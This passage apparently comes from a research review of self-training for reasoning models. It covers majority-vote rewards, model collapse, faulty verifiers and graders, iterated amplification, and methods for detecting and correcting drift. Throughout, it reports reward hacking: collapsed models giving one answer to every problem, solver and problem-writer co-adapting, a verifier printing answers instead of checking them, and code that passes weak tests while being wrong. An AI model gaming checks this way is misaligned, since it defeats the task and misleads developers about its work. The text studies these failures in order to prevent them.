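which approaches certainty as $m$ grows. More samples remove the luck of the draw but not the model's bias. Nor can the model detect the bias from its own answers, because a confident wrong majority looks exactly like a confident correct one.

The table also applies when the correct answer starts with 60%, in which case the model improves. If the correct answer leads by 60 to 40 on seven in ten test questions and trails by the same margin on the rest, the model's average accuracy rises from 54% to 70%, the share of questions on which the correct answer started ahead.

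When the two leading answers are nearly level, chance decides between them. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, calculated how often the runner-up overtakes the leader. If training could adjust each answer separately, the probability would be approximately

$$\Pr(Y>x),\qquad x=\frac{\ln(p_1/p_2)}{\bar\sigma\sqrt{\eta}},$$

where $Y$ is a standard normal variable, $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the starting probabilities of the leader and the runner-up, $\eta$ is the size of the training steps and $\bar\sigma$ measures the noise in the votes. At an exact tie, each answer wins half the time. With a clear lead or very small steps, the leader almost always wins. In a real network, changes to the less popular answers also affect the two leaders, so Hwang and colleagues extended the formula to include this effect.

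In their experiments on multiple-choice questions, they counted a question as decided once one answer reached a probability of 95%. They kept training on some sets of questions for 300 steps, and none of the 1,792 decided questions in those sets changed its winning answer. Further voting therefore seems very unlikely to correct a wrong answer once it has reached that probability.

### Early gains and later collapse

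Shafayat and colleagues got much better results than the 60% example might suggest. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, on three collections of problems and tested it on three different sets of competition problems. At its best, the model trained by voting scored about twice as high as the original, whichever collection it had trained on.

On two of the collections, with 12,000 and 919 problems, the self-judging model's peak score matched that of a model trained with correct answers, within statistical uncertainty. On DAPO, a harder collection of 17,398 problems, it improved at the same rate at first but peaked after roughly 400 to 600 steps, at 75% of the other model's final score. It then deteriorated while the other model continued to improve. It also collapsed when trained on the 12,000 problems for more than two full passes.

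Shafayat and colleagues found that the collapsed model's solutions had become almost random strings of text, followed by the same final answer whatever the problem was. The reward and the model's distance from its starting point both jumped at about the time that accuracy fell. This is a clear example of drift. A model that always gives the same answer is perfectly consistent, so it earns the maximum reward without doing any mathematics.

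Other self-generated rewards have the same weakness. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) compared methods that reward agreement with methods that reward the model's confidence in its own words. All of them first improved the model and then made it worse. The timing of the decline depended mainly on the starting model, not on engineering choices. They conclude from a theoretical analysis that these methods strengthen the model's existing preferences, which helps only if the model tends to be right when it is confident.

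### Which models fail

Experiments by Wang and colleagues show how much the starting model matters. They trained five models by majority voting on each benchmark's questions and measured average accuracy after a fixed number of steps. The table covers three of their six benchmarks: AIME25 (30 hard competition problems), MATH-500 (500 easier ones), and the mathematics part of MMLU-Pro (1,351 questions).

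| Model | AIME25 | MATH-500 | MMLU-Pro mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 0.8% → collapse | 50.7% → 62.3% | 39.5% → 10.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 2.4% → 3.3% | 63.5% → 70.9% | 53.6% → 46.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 6.1% → 17.4% | 74.0% → 79.5% | 72.4% → 76.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | 8.0% → 15.2% | 73.2% → 77.9% | 55.2% → 65.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.3% → collapse | 40.3% → 57.4% | 43.5% → collapse |

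Every model improved on MATH-500, but the two that started out almost always wrong on AIME25 collapsed on that benchmark. Wang and colleagues tracked the process for the smallest Qwen model. Nearly all its pseudo-labels were wrong from the beginning, yet the share of samples that agreed with the vote rose steadily and approached 100% while accuracy fell to zero. The drop was small because the model had little accuracy to lose, but the case shows that a model's samples can agree almost completely and still be wrong.

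But starting accuracy doesn't explain everything. Llama started higher on MMLU-Pro mathematics (43.5%) than on MATH-500 (40.3%), yet it collapsed on MMLU-Pro and gained 17 points on MATH-500. This may be because MMLU-Pro is multiple-choice. A model can raise its agreement with itself on every question at once by favouring one letter, whereas no single number would be a plausible answer to every MATH-500 problem.

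Wang and colleagues also developed a variant that makes smaller updates when the vote is split and revisits questions on which the model's answers were once unanimous. It prevented both of the severe failures on MMLU-Pro, where Llama finished at 45.8% and the smallest Qwen model at 45.3%. On AIME25, the same two models as before still collapsed. The variant addresses close votes, but it cannot correct a large majority for a wrong answer.

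Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, studied what distinguishes models that learn despite poor training signals. They trained models with very few examples, wrong labels, or rewards that the model generated itself. Qwen models generally learned in mathematics and science, which figured heavily in their original training, but not on graph problems. Llama models failed in all three subjects.

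The Llama models produced more diverse outputs than the Qwen models and reached a high training reward sooner. Trained on eight mathematics problems with correct labels, Llama-3.2-3B came close to its maximum reward after 55 steps and gained 10.8 points on MATH-500, while Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B took 302 steps and gained 29.7. Rahman and colleagues found that the models whose reward rose quickly often reached the right answer through reasoning that did not support it, so they were memorising answers instead of learning a method. A quickly rising reward is therefore a poor sign even when the labels are correct. Fine-tuning a Llama model on worked reasoning beforehand enabled it to improve under all three kinds of weak signal, and extra training on mathematical text strengthened the effect.

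### Why wrong votes can cancel out

A model trained on its own majority answers sometimes does better than the original model's majority answers, so voting must do more than strengthen existing preferences. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) cites an experiment in which majority voting among 64 samples scored 66.4% on MATH-500 before training and 85.2% afterwards. Some questions must have gained a correct majority they did not have before, so information must have passed from one problem to another.

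Wilson and colleagues explain this by how training combines the problems in a batch. Each training step updates the model's single set of parameters with the sum of the changes from every problem in the batch. In batches of 64 to 128 problems, a problem's own contribution accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem. A single wrong label therefore does little harm, and the overall harm depends on how the errors from many wrong labels add up.

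If $B$ vectors have length $s$ and an average pairwise cosine of $\bar\rho$, the length of their sum is

$$s\sqrt{B\left(1+(B-1)\bar\rho\right)}.$$

When vectors are unrelated, $\bar\rho$ is zero and the length of their sum grows only with the square root of $B$. When $\bar\rho$ is positive, the length eventually grows in proportion to $B$. With correct labels, the average cosine between the changes that different problems called for was about 0.022 on problems where the original model's majority answer was right. In a batch of 256 such problems, each calling for a change of length 1, the total change has a length of about 41. Suppose that 40 labels are wrong and each adds an error of length 1. The errors sum to a length of about 6 if their directions are unrelated, but to 40 if they all point the same way, which is about as large as the total change from correct labels.

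The measured errors of majority voting were close to unrelated. Across five models, Wilson and colleagues estimated the cosine between the average update from voting and the average update from correct labels, and it was 1 within the margin of error every time. They then corrupted correct labels deliberately to separate the number of errors from their structure:

| Reward | Share of wrong rewards | Estimated cosine with the correct update |
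|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 0.997 |
| Labels reversed at random | 20.4% | 1.011 |
| Labels reversed by a rule based on length | 20.4% | 0.287 |
| Labels reversed by the same rule | 31.4% | −0.129 |

Estimates can slightly exceed 1 because of sampling error. Training kept its direction when a fifth of the labels were reversed at random, but lost it when the same number were reversed by a rule that favoured some lengths over others. With more of these rule-based reversals, the model moved away from the correct direction.

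This also explains how voting can correct a wrong majority answer. The original model's majority answer was wrong on 66 of the hardest MATH-500 problems. After 20 steps of training on other problems, the majority answer was right on 13 of them, about three times as many as chance variation between samples would produce.

Correct labels still worked better, raising majority-vote accuracy on MATH-500 from 74.7% to 84.5%, compared with 77.2% for self-generated labels. Single-answer accuracy rose by similar amounts, 23.7 points with self-generated labels and 26.2 with correct ones, so voting mainly taught the model to give its majority answer more reliably. Wilson and colleagues trained only one model, a Qwen model, and only for a short time. They note that Qwen models can improve even with rewards unrelated to correctness. Their result explains the early gains that Shafayat and colleagues found,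 but not the later collapse.

### How shared mistakes take over

Ding offers an explanation for the collapse that fits well with these findings. In a simplified model, each of $N$ problems has two possible answers, and the log-odds of the first answer to problem $i$ are $z_i=u_i+\lambda v$. The term $u_i$ concerns that problem alone. The term $v$ is shared by all of them and could represent a favourite number, a format or a preferred letter, while $\lambda$ measures its influence. When the model votes among three samples, the log-odds change on average at the rate

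$$\frac{dz_i}{dt}=\frac{\eta}{N}F(z_i)+\eta\lambda^2\langle F\rangle,\qquad F=p(1-p)(2p-1),$$

where $p$ is the probability of the first answer and $\langle F\rangle$ is the average of $F$ over all the problems. $F$ is positive when $p$ exceeds one half and negative when it is below, so the first term pushes each problem towards its own majority answer. For the answer with 60%, it equals 0.048.

The second term pushes every problem the same way. If half the problems lean towards each answer, the pushes cancel. But while the model is still undecided, with $p$ between about 21% and 79%, a small imbalance makes itself larger. More problems also slow down the first term, since each receives only a share $1/N$ of the training, but not the second. A large collection therefore gives the shared preference more time to grow before the individual problems have settled. Collapse follows if the number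 of problems exceeds roughly

$$N_c=\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda^2\ln(0.096/F)},$$

where $\delta$ is the size of the initial imbalance and $F$ is taken at the model's starting confidence. With $\lambda=0.1$ and $\delta=0.01$, chosen only for illustration, the limit is about 660 problems if the model starts at 60% confidence and about 3,400 if it starts at 70%. Above 79% the theory predicts no collapse at all.

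The theory accounts for a puzzling result that Ding takes from He, Zuo and colleagues. Training on 128 problems or fewer was stable, while training on 512 or more consistently led the model to exploit the reward. Ding also trained a small neural network by voting. Removing the shared direction from the network prevented collapse entirely, and restoring it caused collapse. The theory's predictions ranked the training runs by risk, but they were right no more often than a forecaster who always predicted collapse.

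Success or collapse therefore depends on whether the mistakes stay unrelated throughout training. Wilson and colleagues found that they were slightly related even in a short run. The errors at different steps had an average cosine of 0.030, far below the 0.400 of the correct updates but above the 0.001 of a random reward. A common component of that size hardly matters over nine steps, but over hundreds it could grow as Ding describes, especially if the model trains on the same problems repeatedly.

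He, Zuo and colleagues found that a small set of problems can prevent collapse even when the majority answer is wrong on every problem at the start. But two of the five models that Wang and colleagues trained still collapsed on the 30 problems of AIME25.

### Problems the model writes itself

Some systems also generate the questions. In R-Zero, one model writes problems, another solves them, and a majority vote supplies the answers. He, Zuo and colleagues explain that the problem writer gets the highest reward when the solver is about 50% confident, which keeps the problems from becoming too easy or too hard.

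This target makes sense for learning, but it also favours problems on which the vote may be unreliable. Suppose the leading answer has 50% of the samples on each of two problems. On the first, that answer is correct and the rest are scattered mistakes. On the second, it is a common misconception, and the correct answer has only 30%. A large vote will almost always be right on the first problem and wrong on the second, but the writer gets the same reward for both. As the solver improves, the writer has to find harder problems to keep it at 50%, and misconceptions may well become more common on those problems.

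*Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026) gives evidence that pseudo-labels need not get worse. Its method has correct labels for a fraction of the problems and selects which of the others the model will label. Over three rounds, the model's answers became more consistent and its pseudo-labels more accurate, even as it moved on to harder problems. Unlike R-Zero, this method can rely on some correct labels, so the result doesn't show that a loop without any would behave the same way.

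*MM-Zero* (2026) reports steady gains from training a model on visual problems it generated itself, without outside data. An 8-billion-parameter model improved from 50.7% to 54.1% on visual mathematics in three rounds, and average accuracy reached 56.6% after two more. The gains had not levelled off after these five rounds, but a decline may appear later. A language model also graded the test answers.

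Other designs use information from outside the model. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) keeps R-Zero's two roles but shows the problem writer a few human-written examples and mixes human-written problems into the training set. It calls R-Zero ungrounded and contrasts it with two other systems, one that is limited to programming tasks and runs the code, and another that draws its questions from a large collection of documents.

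Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* that the solver, problem writer and evaluator in an ungrounded system can adapt to one another while performance by any independent standard stalls or declines. For example, the problem writer could learn to produce ambiguous questions that reliably split the vote. The solver could then learn which reading usually wins the vote, and both rewards would rise without any gain in mathematical skill.

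### Proofs graded by a model

Voting requires short answers that a program can compare. Two written proofs of the same theorem rarely match word for word, so a model has to read them and look for faults. DeepSeek's model DeepSeekMath-V2 both writes and grades proofs in ordinary mathematical language. According to *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), training alternates between improving the grading and using it to improve the proofs.

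A step called meta-verification checks whether the faults that the grader reports are real, since a grader can reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. For example, a proof might divide by a number that could be zero, and the grader might reject it because of an imaginary error in the next line. If training scored only the verdict, it would reward this mistake, and the prover would learn to change the correct line and leave the division as it was.

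The prover also earns rewards for finding and fixing faults before it submits a proof. When proofs become too hard to judge in a single reading, the system uses more computation to grade them and trains the grader further on the resulting labels, without human annotation.

Repeated grading helps catch gaps that the grader sometimes misses. If a single reading finds a certain gap 60% of the time, eight independent readings will find it at least once in 99.9% of cases. But if the grader doesn't recognise the gap as a fault, all eight will miss it, and the proof will enter the grader's own training data labelled as sound. Voting has the same limit, since extra samples reduce inconsistency but not bias. Meta-verification doesn't solve this problem, because it examines only the faults that the grader reports.

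Still, grading has an advantage over voting because a proof can be easier to check than to find. The grader may recognise a mistake that the prover usually makes, whereas voting always selects the most common answer. He, Zuo and colleagues found that a model that checked its own solutions kept improving without the collapse they saw with voting and confidence, though they call this evidence preliminary. DeepSeekMath-V2's strong performance on competition mathematics suggests that its grading remained useful on such problems, but its developers acknowledge that research-level mathematics remains a significant challenge.

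### Human judgement as the standard

For many questions neither a kernel nor an answer key exists, and the standard is what a careful person would conclude. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei proposed a form of expert iteration for such cases in 2018, in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*. They called it iterated amplification. The expert is a person who can consult copies of the current model, so the copies do the work that tree search did in Hex. One round goes as follows:

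1. The person receives a question that is too hard to answer alone and divides it into smaller ones.
2. Copies of the model answer the smaller questions.
3. The person combines their answers into an answer to the original question.
4. The model trains to give that answer directly, and copies of the improved model assist the person in the next round.

A person who has to judge a 200-page proof might ask a separate copy of the model to check each lemma, then decide whether the lemmas together establish the theorem. After training, a single copy could judge a proof of that length, and the person could use several copies to judge a longer one. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei tested the idea on algorithmic problems, which are much simpler than open questions of human judgement. Work on self-training still cites the proposal, including *J-Zero* (2026), which combines a problem writer, a solver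 and a judge.

In a replacement loop with Lean, the kernel checks every new target, so a bad round cannot spoil the next. Iterated amplification has no such check, so each round must preserve the quality of judgement. First, the person and the copies of the assistant must together reach a conclusion the person would endorse after enough time to think the whole question through. The newly trained model must then reproduce that judgement, including on questions unlike those it trained on. If either step fails, the next round starts from a worse assistant.

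The main objection is that errors compound. Suppose that the person divides each question into $m$ parts, that a copy answers each part wrongly with a small probability $e_k$, and that a share $c$ of these errors escapes the person's notice and spoils the final answer. If training adds new errors at a rate $d$, the error rate in the next round is approximately

$$e_{k+1}=mc\,e_k+d.$$

Let $m$ be 5 and let both $d$ and the starting error rate be 0.1%. If the person overlooks one error in ten, $mc$ is 0.5 and the error rate never exceeds 0.2%. If the person overlooks four in ten, $mc$ is 2 and the error rate roughly doubles each round, reaching almost 13% after six rounds.

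Errors need not compound if people catch them faster than splitting questions into parts multiplies them. Catching errors gets harder as the questions grow, because the person understands a smaller share of each answer and has to trust more of it. Asking several copies of the model the same question gives limited protection, because they tend to make the same mistakes.

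## How can drift be detected and corrected?

Developers cannot detect drift from the training reward, because it rises both when a model's solutions improve and when the model learns to satisfy a faulty check. To tell the two apart, they need a second, stronger check on problems outside the training set. If the checks disagree, developers can remove bad training targets, repair the original check or go back to an earlier model.

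When a model is trained by majority vote, its reward can stop indicating whether its answers are correct. Rahman and colleagues trained a Qwen model this way. After 846 steps, it correctly worked out that the answer to one problem was 68.4 grams of sucrose and that the maximum speed in another was $\tau_0/k$, but it gave 0 as its final answer to both. All its attempts agreed on 0, so each earned the full reward.

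### Measuring the gap between two checks

Let $V$ be the training check and $S$ a stronger check, each giving 1 to a solution it accepts and 0 to one it rejects. The model writes a solution $y_i$ to each of $n$ held-out problems $x_i$, and the gap is

$$G=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[V(x_i,y_i)-S(x_i,y_i)\right].$$

If the training check accepts 90% of the solutions and a stronger check accepts 70% of them, the gap is 20 percentage points. For LongCat-Flash-Prover, this gap fell from about 70 points to 20 after its developers' correction, though they measured it on training problems.

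The stronger check can be a larger set of tests, an independent proof checker or an expert. It can be slow because it only has to cover a sample. If the training check wrongly accepts 10% of solutions and makes no other errors, 400 problems are enough to estimate the gap with a standard error of 1.5 percentage points.

The gap $G$ can be small even when the training check makes many errors, because wrong acceptances and wrong rejections cancel out. For example, if the check wrongly accepts 10% of solutions and wrongly rejects another 10%, $G$ is zero. It is therefore better to count the two kinds of error separately.

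A large gap between the reward and actual correctness does not always mean drift. In Zhang's experiment, incomplete tests inflated the reward by 8.37 points, but the share of rewarded programs that were wrong hardly changed during training. A growing gap would suggest that the model is drifting, though even a steady one makes the reward misleading.

The stronger check has to stay out of training. If it also selected the training targets, the model could learn to exploit the check's faults, and developers would need a third check to detect this.

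### Testing a check before training

Some faults are visible before training starts. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) studied a task for which a program can calculate the true score exactly. A model had to explain why an access-control policy allowed or blocked a request. Each request had ten features, such as the user's role, with 124,416 possible combinations, so the program could work out which features decided the outcome. An explanation scored well if it cited those features and no others.

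The researchers built seven kinds of faulty check and tested them on prepared explanations of known quality. They measured each check's selection error, the probability that it prefers the worse of two explanations, with a tie counting as half an error. A perfect check scores 0, and random choice scores 0.5.

They then trained a model with 4 billion parameters against each check for 150 steps, while the exact check scored every output without affecting the training. The model's true score on new policies was 0.731 at the start. The table shows most of the checks, with two final scores where the researchers ran the training twice:

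| Training check | Selection error | Final true score |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Treats some related features as the same | 0.030 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Misreads 5% of features at random | 0.043 | 0.821 |
| Ignores irrelevant features if the important ones are present | 0.132 | 0.692 |
| Misreads 15% of features at random | 0.143 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Asks only whether the cited features are enough to settle the decision | 0.208 | 0.667, 0.639 |
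| Misreads 30% of features at random | 0.308 | 0.641 |
| Looks only at the stated decision | 0.504 | 0.714 |

The check that tested only whether the cited features were sufficient produced clear drift. In one run, the final model scored 0.940 on this check across 96 held-out cases, while its true score had fallen to 0.667. The suggested fix is to subtract credit for citing irrelevant features.

The check that looked only at the decision had the highest selection error but did less damage than several others. It soon gave every attempt the same reward, so the model learned nothing in 137 of the 150 steps. Arunkumar and colleagues therefore estimated the damage, meaning the true score lost compared with training on the exact check, as

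$$\text{damage}\approx\beta\,s\,u,$$

where $s$ is the selection error and $u$ is the share of steps in which the rewards differed. The factor $\beta$ was 1.81 for checks that overrated explanations on average and 0.77 for those that underrated them. Overrating is worse because it can reward a bad habit that the model is able to learn, while underrating mostly wastes good examples.

A check's average error does not reliably predict how much it harms training. One check that used an outdated policy eventually underrated the model by more than 0.3, yet the model trained on it finished at 0.875 and 0.840, about the same as with the exact check. The outdated check still ranked explanations nearly correctly, and this kind of training depends mainly on the ranking.

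The formula's coefficients did not hold in a second implementation. The check that tested only whether the features were enough had led to a loss of about 0.22 in the original experiments, but the loss was between 0.02 and 0.10 in ten further runs. Testing a check beforehand can therefore show which faults are dangerous, but not how much harm they will do. Such testing needs no training run, but it needs examples of known quality, and few tasks have an exact score to provide them.

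For programming tasks, Zhang used a version of the audit that takes fewer resources. The untrained model wrote 16 programs for each task, and Zhang counted those that passed the original tests but failed a larger set. These counts predicted which tasks would later reward wrong programs, with a rank correlation of 0.80. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) similarly recommends comparing a permissive version of a verifier with a stricter one and inspecting the cases where their results differ.

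### Rechecking stored targets

Wrong solutions may already be in the training data by the time anyone finds a fault. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) looked for them in the data used to fine-tune SWE-agent-LM-32B, a programming model. The data were 5,016 records of an AI agent's work, each kept because the agent's final code passed the task's tests.

Rajan ran 873 of these solutions alongside the reference solutions on the same inputs. In 169 cases (19.4%), the results differed on something the task description covered. Many differences were harmless, such as a change in the order of a list, so a language model reviewed each one. It judged 60 solutions (6.9% of the 873) to be wrong.

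A second language model also marked 56 of the 60 as wrong, along with another 32, which puts the error rate between 6.4% and 10.5%. No person labelled the cases, so both models may have missed the same errors. The comparisons cost about $46 in model fees, or five cents per solution. The same method found that 5.4% of solutions were wrong in a second collection and 2.3% in a third.

Formal proofs are easier to recheck because checking them requires no reference solution. An independent checker running at the speed reported for Goedel-Prover could recheck one stored proof for each of 1.78 million statements in about 40 minutes on 8,000 processors. This would catch a fault in the original checker unless both checkers shared it.

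### Repairing weak tests

Removing a wrong solution does little good if the same tests will accept it again. Adding a test that the wrong solution fails can prevent this, but language models often write such tests incorrectly. In Rajan's experiments, 65 of 105 model-written tests (61.9%) rejected the reference solution, so training on them would have penalised the model for correct solutions.

Another language model's judgements of the repairs were not reliable either. In one comparison, the model classified 7 of 8 tasks as fixed, but tests confirmed only one. An earlier version of the paper relied on such judgements and reported 9 of 11 tasks repaired.

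Rajan's procedure runs each new test on the reference solution and on the wrong solution it is meant to catch, and keeps the test only if the reference solution passes and the wrong one fails. A larger audit eventually identified 324 wrong solutions in the programming model's training data. The procedure produced working tests for 290 of them. For the other 34, no test met both conditions. A new test may still miss a different wrong solution to the same task.

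Some tests ran correctly but checked the wrong thing. In two tasks from the third collection, the tests covered only unrelated changes that the original programmers had made at the same time. A program could ignore the stated problem and still earn the full reward, much as Lean accepts a valid proof of a mistranslated theorem.

Repairing tests can give developers a reward they can trust without making the model much better. In Zhang's experiment, larger test sets removed the inflated reward but barely changed the score on new tasks.

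### Keeping earlier targets

If developers keep the teacher's original proof and every later replacement, they can undo a bad replacement by restoring the shortest earlier proof that passes a recheck.

Keeping every replaced proof would take little storage. NeuRes made an average of 6.6 replacements per proof, so a complete history for its 8,000 formulas would add at most about 53,000 proofs. Developers also need saved copies of the model, like the one LongCat-Flash-Prover's developers went back to, because restoring the old targets does not undo what the model has learned.

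The closest experimental evidence on training targets comes from majority voting. Shafayat and colleagues had the original model vote once on every problem, then used those answers as fixed training labels. Training was much more stable than when the changing model supplied its own labels, and the trained model reached a comparable score. Fixed labels cannot drift with the model, but they also cannot improve. Keeping a history of the targets avoids this trade-off because the targets can still change and developers can reverse a bad change.

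### Adding tool checks to majority votes

A majority vote has no way to reject a popular wrong answer. Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, gave more weight to solutions whose answers a separate calculation had confirmed. Each question goes through these steps:

1. The model writes 64 solutions.
2. A second language model reads each solution and writes a short Python program that recalculates the answer from the question.
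3. The computer runs the program. If the result matches the solution's answer, that solution receives five votes instead of one.
4. The answer with the most votes becomes the pseudo-label, and the model trains on 32 of the solutions, with a reward for those that match it.

Suppose that 30 of the 64 solutions share a wrong answer and 12 have the correct one. An ordinary vote chooses the wrong answer. If the calculation confirms 8 of the correct solutions and 3 of the wrong ones, the correct answer receives $8\times5+4=44$ votes and the wrong one $3\times5+27=42$. More generally, let $n_c$ and $n_w$ be the numbers of solutions with the correct answer and the popular wrong one, and let $a$ and $b$ be the shares of each that the calculation confirms. The correct answer beats the wrong one if

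$$n_c(1+4a)>n_w(1+4b).$$

Even a perfect calculation, with $a=1$ and $b=0$, cannot rescue the correct answer if the wrong one is more than five times as common.

The researchers compared this method with ordinary voting for five models on three sets of competition problems. It did better in all 15 comparisons. The table shows the percentage of problems solved on the hardest set, AIME 2024, and the easiest, MATH-500:

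| Model | AIME 2024, ordinary vote | AIME 2024, with tool | MATH-500, ordinary vote | MATH-500, with tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15.8 | 20.8 | 73.0 | 74.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 3.5 | 4.1 | 63.2 | 65.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 36.4 | 40.0 | 88.4 | 89.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 7.5 | 8.3 | 40.0 | 42.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 13.3 | 17.1 | 61.6 | 63.3 |

Many of these gains are small compared with the variation between repeated tests, and AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the consistent direction of the gains is more convincing than any single figure. The improvement was much larger on logic puzzles, which a solver can check reliably. Ordinary voting lowered accuracy on these puzzles from 52.1% to 48.6%, while voting with the solver raised it to 78.5%.

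Running the code accounted for about half of the five-point gain on AIME 2024. When the second model judged the solutions without running code, the score was 18.3. Even with code, its verdicts were right only 73.2% of the time. This is why extra votes worked better than discarding every unconfirmed solution, which would also have thrown away many correct ones.

A verifier that is too weak can make training results worse. When Liao and colleagues trained a half-billion-parameter model using a verifier of the same size, the average score was 14.3, compared with 15.7 using ordinary voting. The verifier often wrote programs that just printed the answer they were supposed to check.

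Checking all 64 solutions used 61% more tokens than an ordinary vote. But 16 checked solutions were enough to reach 20.0 on AIME 2024, with 60% fewer tokens than an ordinary vote among 64. The method works only when a program can calculate the answer, so it does not extend to written proofs or matters of judgement.

### Stopping early

Models that train on their own votes often improve before they collapse, so a small set of problems with known answers can show when to stop. Shafayat and colleagues set aside 1% of the DAPO collection, about 174 problems. Performance on these problems peaked at about the same training step as on the other test sets, and the model saved at that step was close to its best on all of them.

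Tracking accuracy on labelled problems takes few resources and can reveal drift, but it does not correct the cause. It also works only if the labelled problems resemble those that matter. With one answer to each of 174 problems and an accuracy of 30%, the standard error is about 3.5 percentage points, so a slow decline could go unnoticed for some time. Sampling several answers to each problem reduces this error.

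Shafayat and colleagues also postponed the collapse by training on only the easiest third of the problems. They could select these without an answer key by choosing the problems on which the original model's answers agreed with each other most often. The model kept improving through three passes over this smaller set and did about as well as one trained on the full set with correct answers.

### Mixing in original data

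A loop that trains only on its latest outputs can lose methods and rare cases in the original data. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) tested whether keeping the old data prevents this. They trained small language models on a collection of children's stories, had each model write a new collection of the same size, and trained the next model either on the new stories alone or on the new stories and all the earlier ones.

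The error on real test stories rose from round to round when new stories replaced old ones, but stayed level or fell when the stories accumulated. The larger amount of data did not fully explain this difference, because models still got worse, though more slowly, when the growing collection contained only generated stories. Accumulation also prevented the decline in a model that generates molecular structures, but only slowed it in one that generates faces.

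A simplified theory with linear models explains the difference. If new data replace the old, every round adds the same amount of error. If all the data are generated but the collection grows, round $i$ adds about $1/i$ of that amount. If everything stays in the collection, it adds at most $1/i^2$, and the total never exceeds $\pi^2/6\approx1.64$. Relative to the first model's error, this gives:

| Rounds | New data replace old | Growing, generated data only | All data kept |
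|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | at most 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | at most 1.63 |

Researchers still disagree about how much real data is necessary. *Position* (2025) points out that when data accumulate, the share of real data shrinks towards zero, but the error does not grow indefinitely. Avoiding collapse is a modest goal, however, and *From Collapse to Improvement* (2026) argues that accumulation cannot make a model better from round to round.

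Adding fresh real data can correct drift. In an image experiment in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (2026), every mixture that included new real images improved on the first model. The generated images still made results worse. When they made up three quarters of the data, the distance from real images was above 27 (lower is better), compared with 13.8 for a model trained on the real images alone. The experiment ran each mixture only once.

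*Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026), by contrast, finds that if a fixed share $p$ of the data comes from a source with the wrong parameters, part of the error remains however much data there is. This part is proportional to $p^2$, so halving the synthetic share cuts it to a quarter. The two results are compatible if the generator in the image experiment improves as real data arrive, whereas the faulty source in the regression stays equally wrong.

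None of these experiments used a verifier to filter the generated data, so they apply only indirectly to a loop that checks every proof. Mixing in the teacher's proofs could preserve methods that the shorter proofs no longer use. But it would also train the model on longer proofs, when the aim is to shorten them, and it wouldn't remove any invalid proofs from the training data.

### Three proofs of one theorem

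Suppose a teacher supplies a 40-step Lean proof. The model finds a 25-step proof, which replaces it, and later finds a suspiciously short six-step proof. All three pass the training check. The six-step proof could be a real improvement, since it is 85% shorter than the teacher's and the largest reduction in the NeuRes experiments was 86%. It could also be invalid, or it could be a valid proof of a statement that doesn't match what its author intended.

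| Measure | If the six-step proof is invalid | If it proves the wrong statement |
|---|---|---|
| Recheck with an independent verifier | Rejects it, unless the verifier shares the fault | Accepts it |
| Keep earlier targets | Allows a return to the 25-step proof | Restores a proof of the same wrong statement |
| Test the verifier before training | Finds the fault if the test proofs trigger it | Finds nothing wrong with the verifier |
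| Repair the check | Stops the verifier from accepting it again | Corrects the statement, once someone notices the error |
| Add tool checks to votes | Does not apply to proofs | Does not apply to proofs |
| Stop early on a labelled set | Unlikely to react to one bad target | Unlikely to react to one bad target |
| Mix in original data | Keeps the 40-step proof in training but does not remove the bad one | Adds another proof of the same wrong statement |

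An invalid six-step proof is therefore fairly easy to deal with. An independent checker rejects it, and the 25-step proof becomes the training target again if it passes the same check. If the model has trained on many such invalid proofs, the developers also restore a copy saved before it trained on the first one.

Every sound checker will accept the six-step proof even if the formal statement mistranslates the original theorem, so someone has to compare the two. Trying a few values is a quick first check, and it would have exposed the mistranslation in the earlier exercise about $(a-b)(b-a)$.

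After correcting the statement, the developers can check all three proofs against it. The teacher's 40-step proof might still work if its argument was more general than the original statement required. The shortest proof that passes becomes the new target. If none passes, the problem has no target until the model or the teacher proves the corrected statement.
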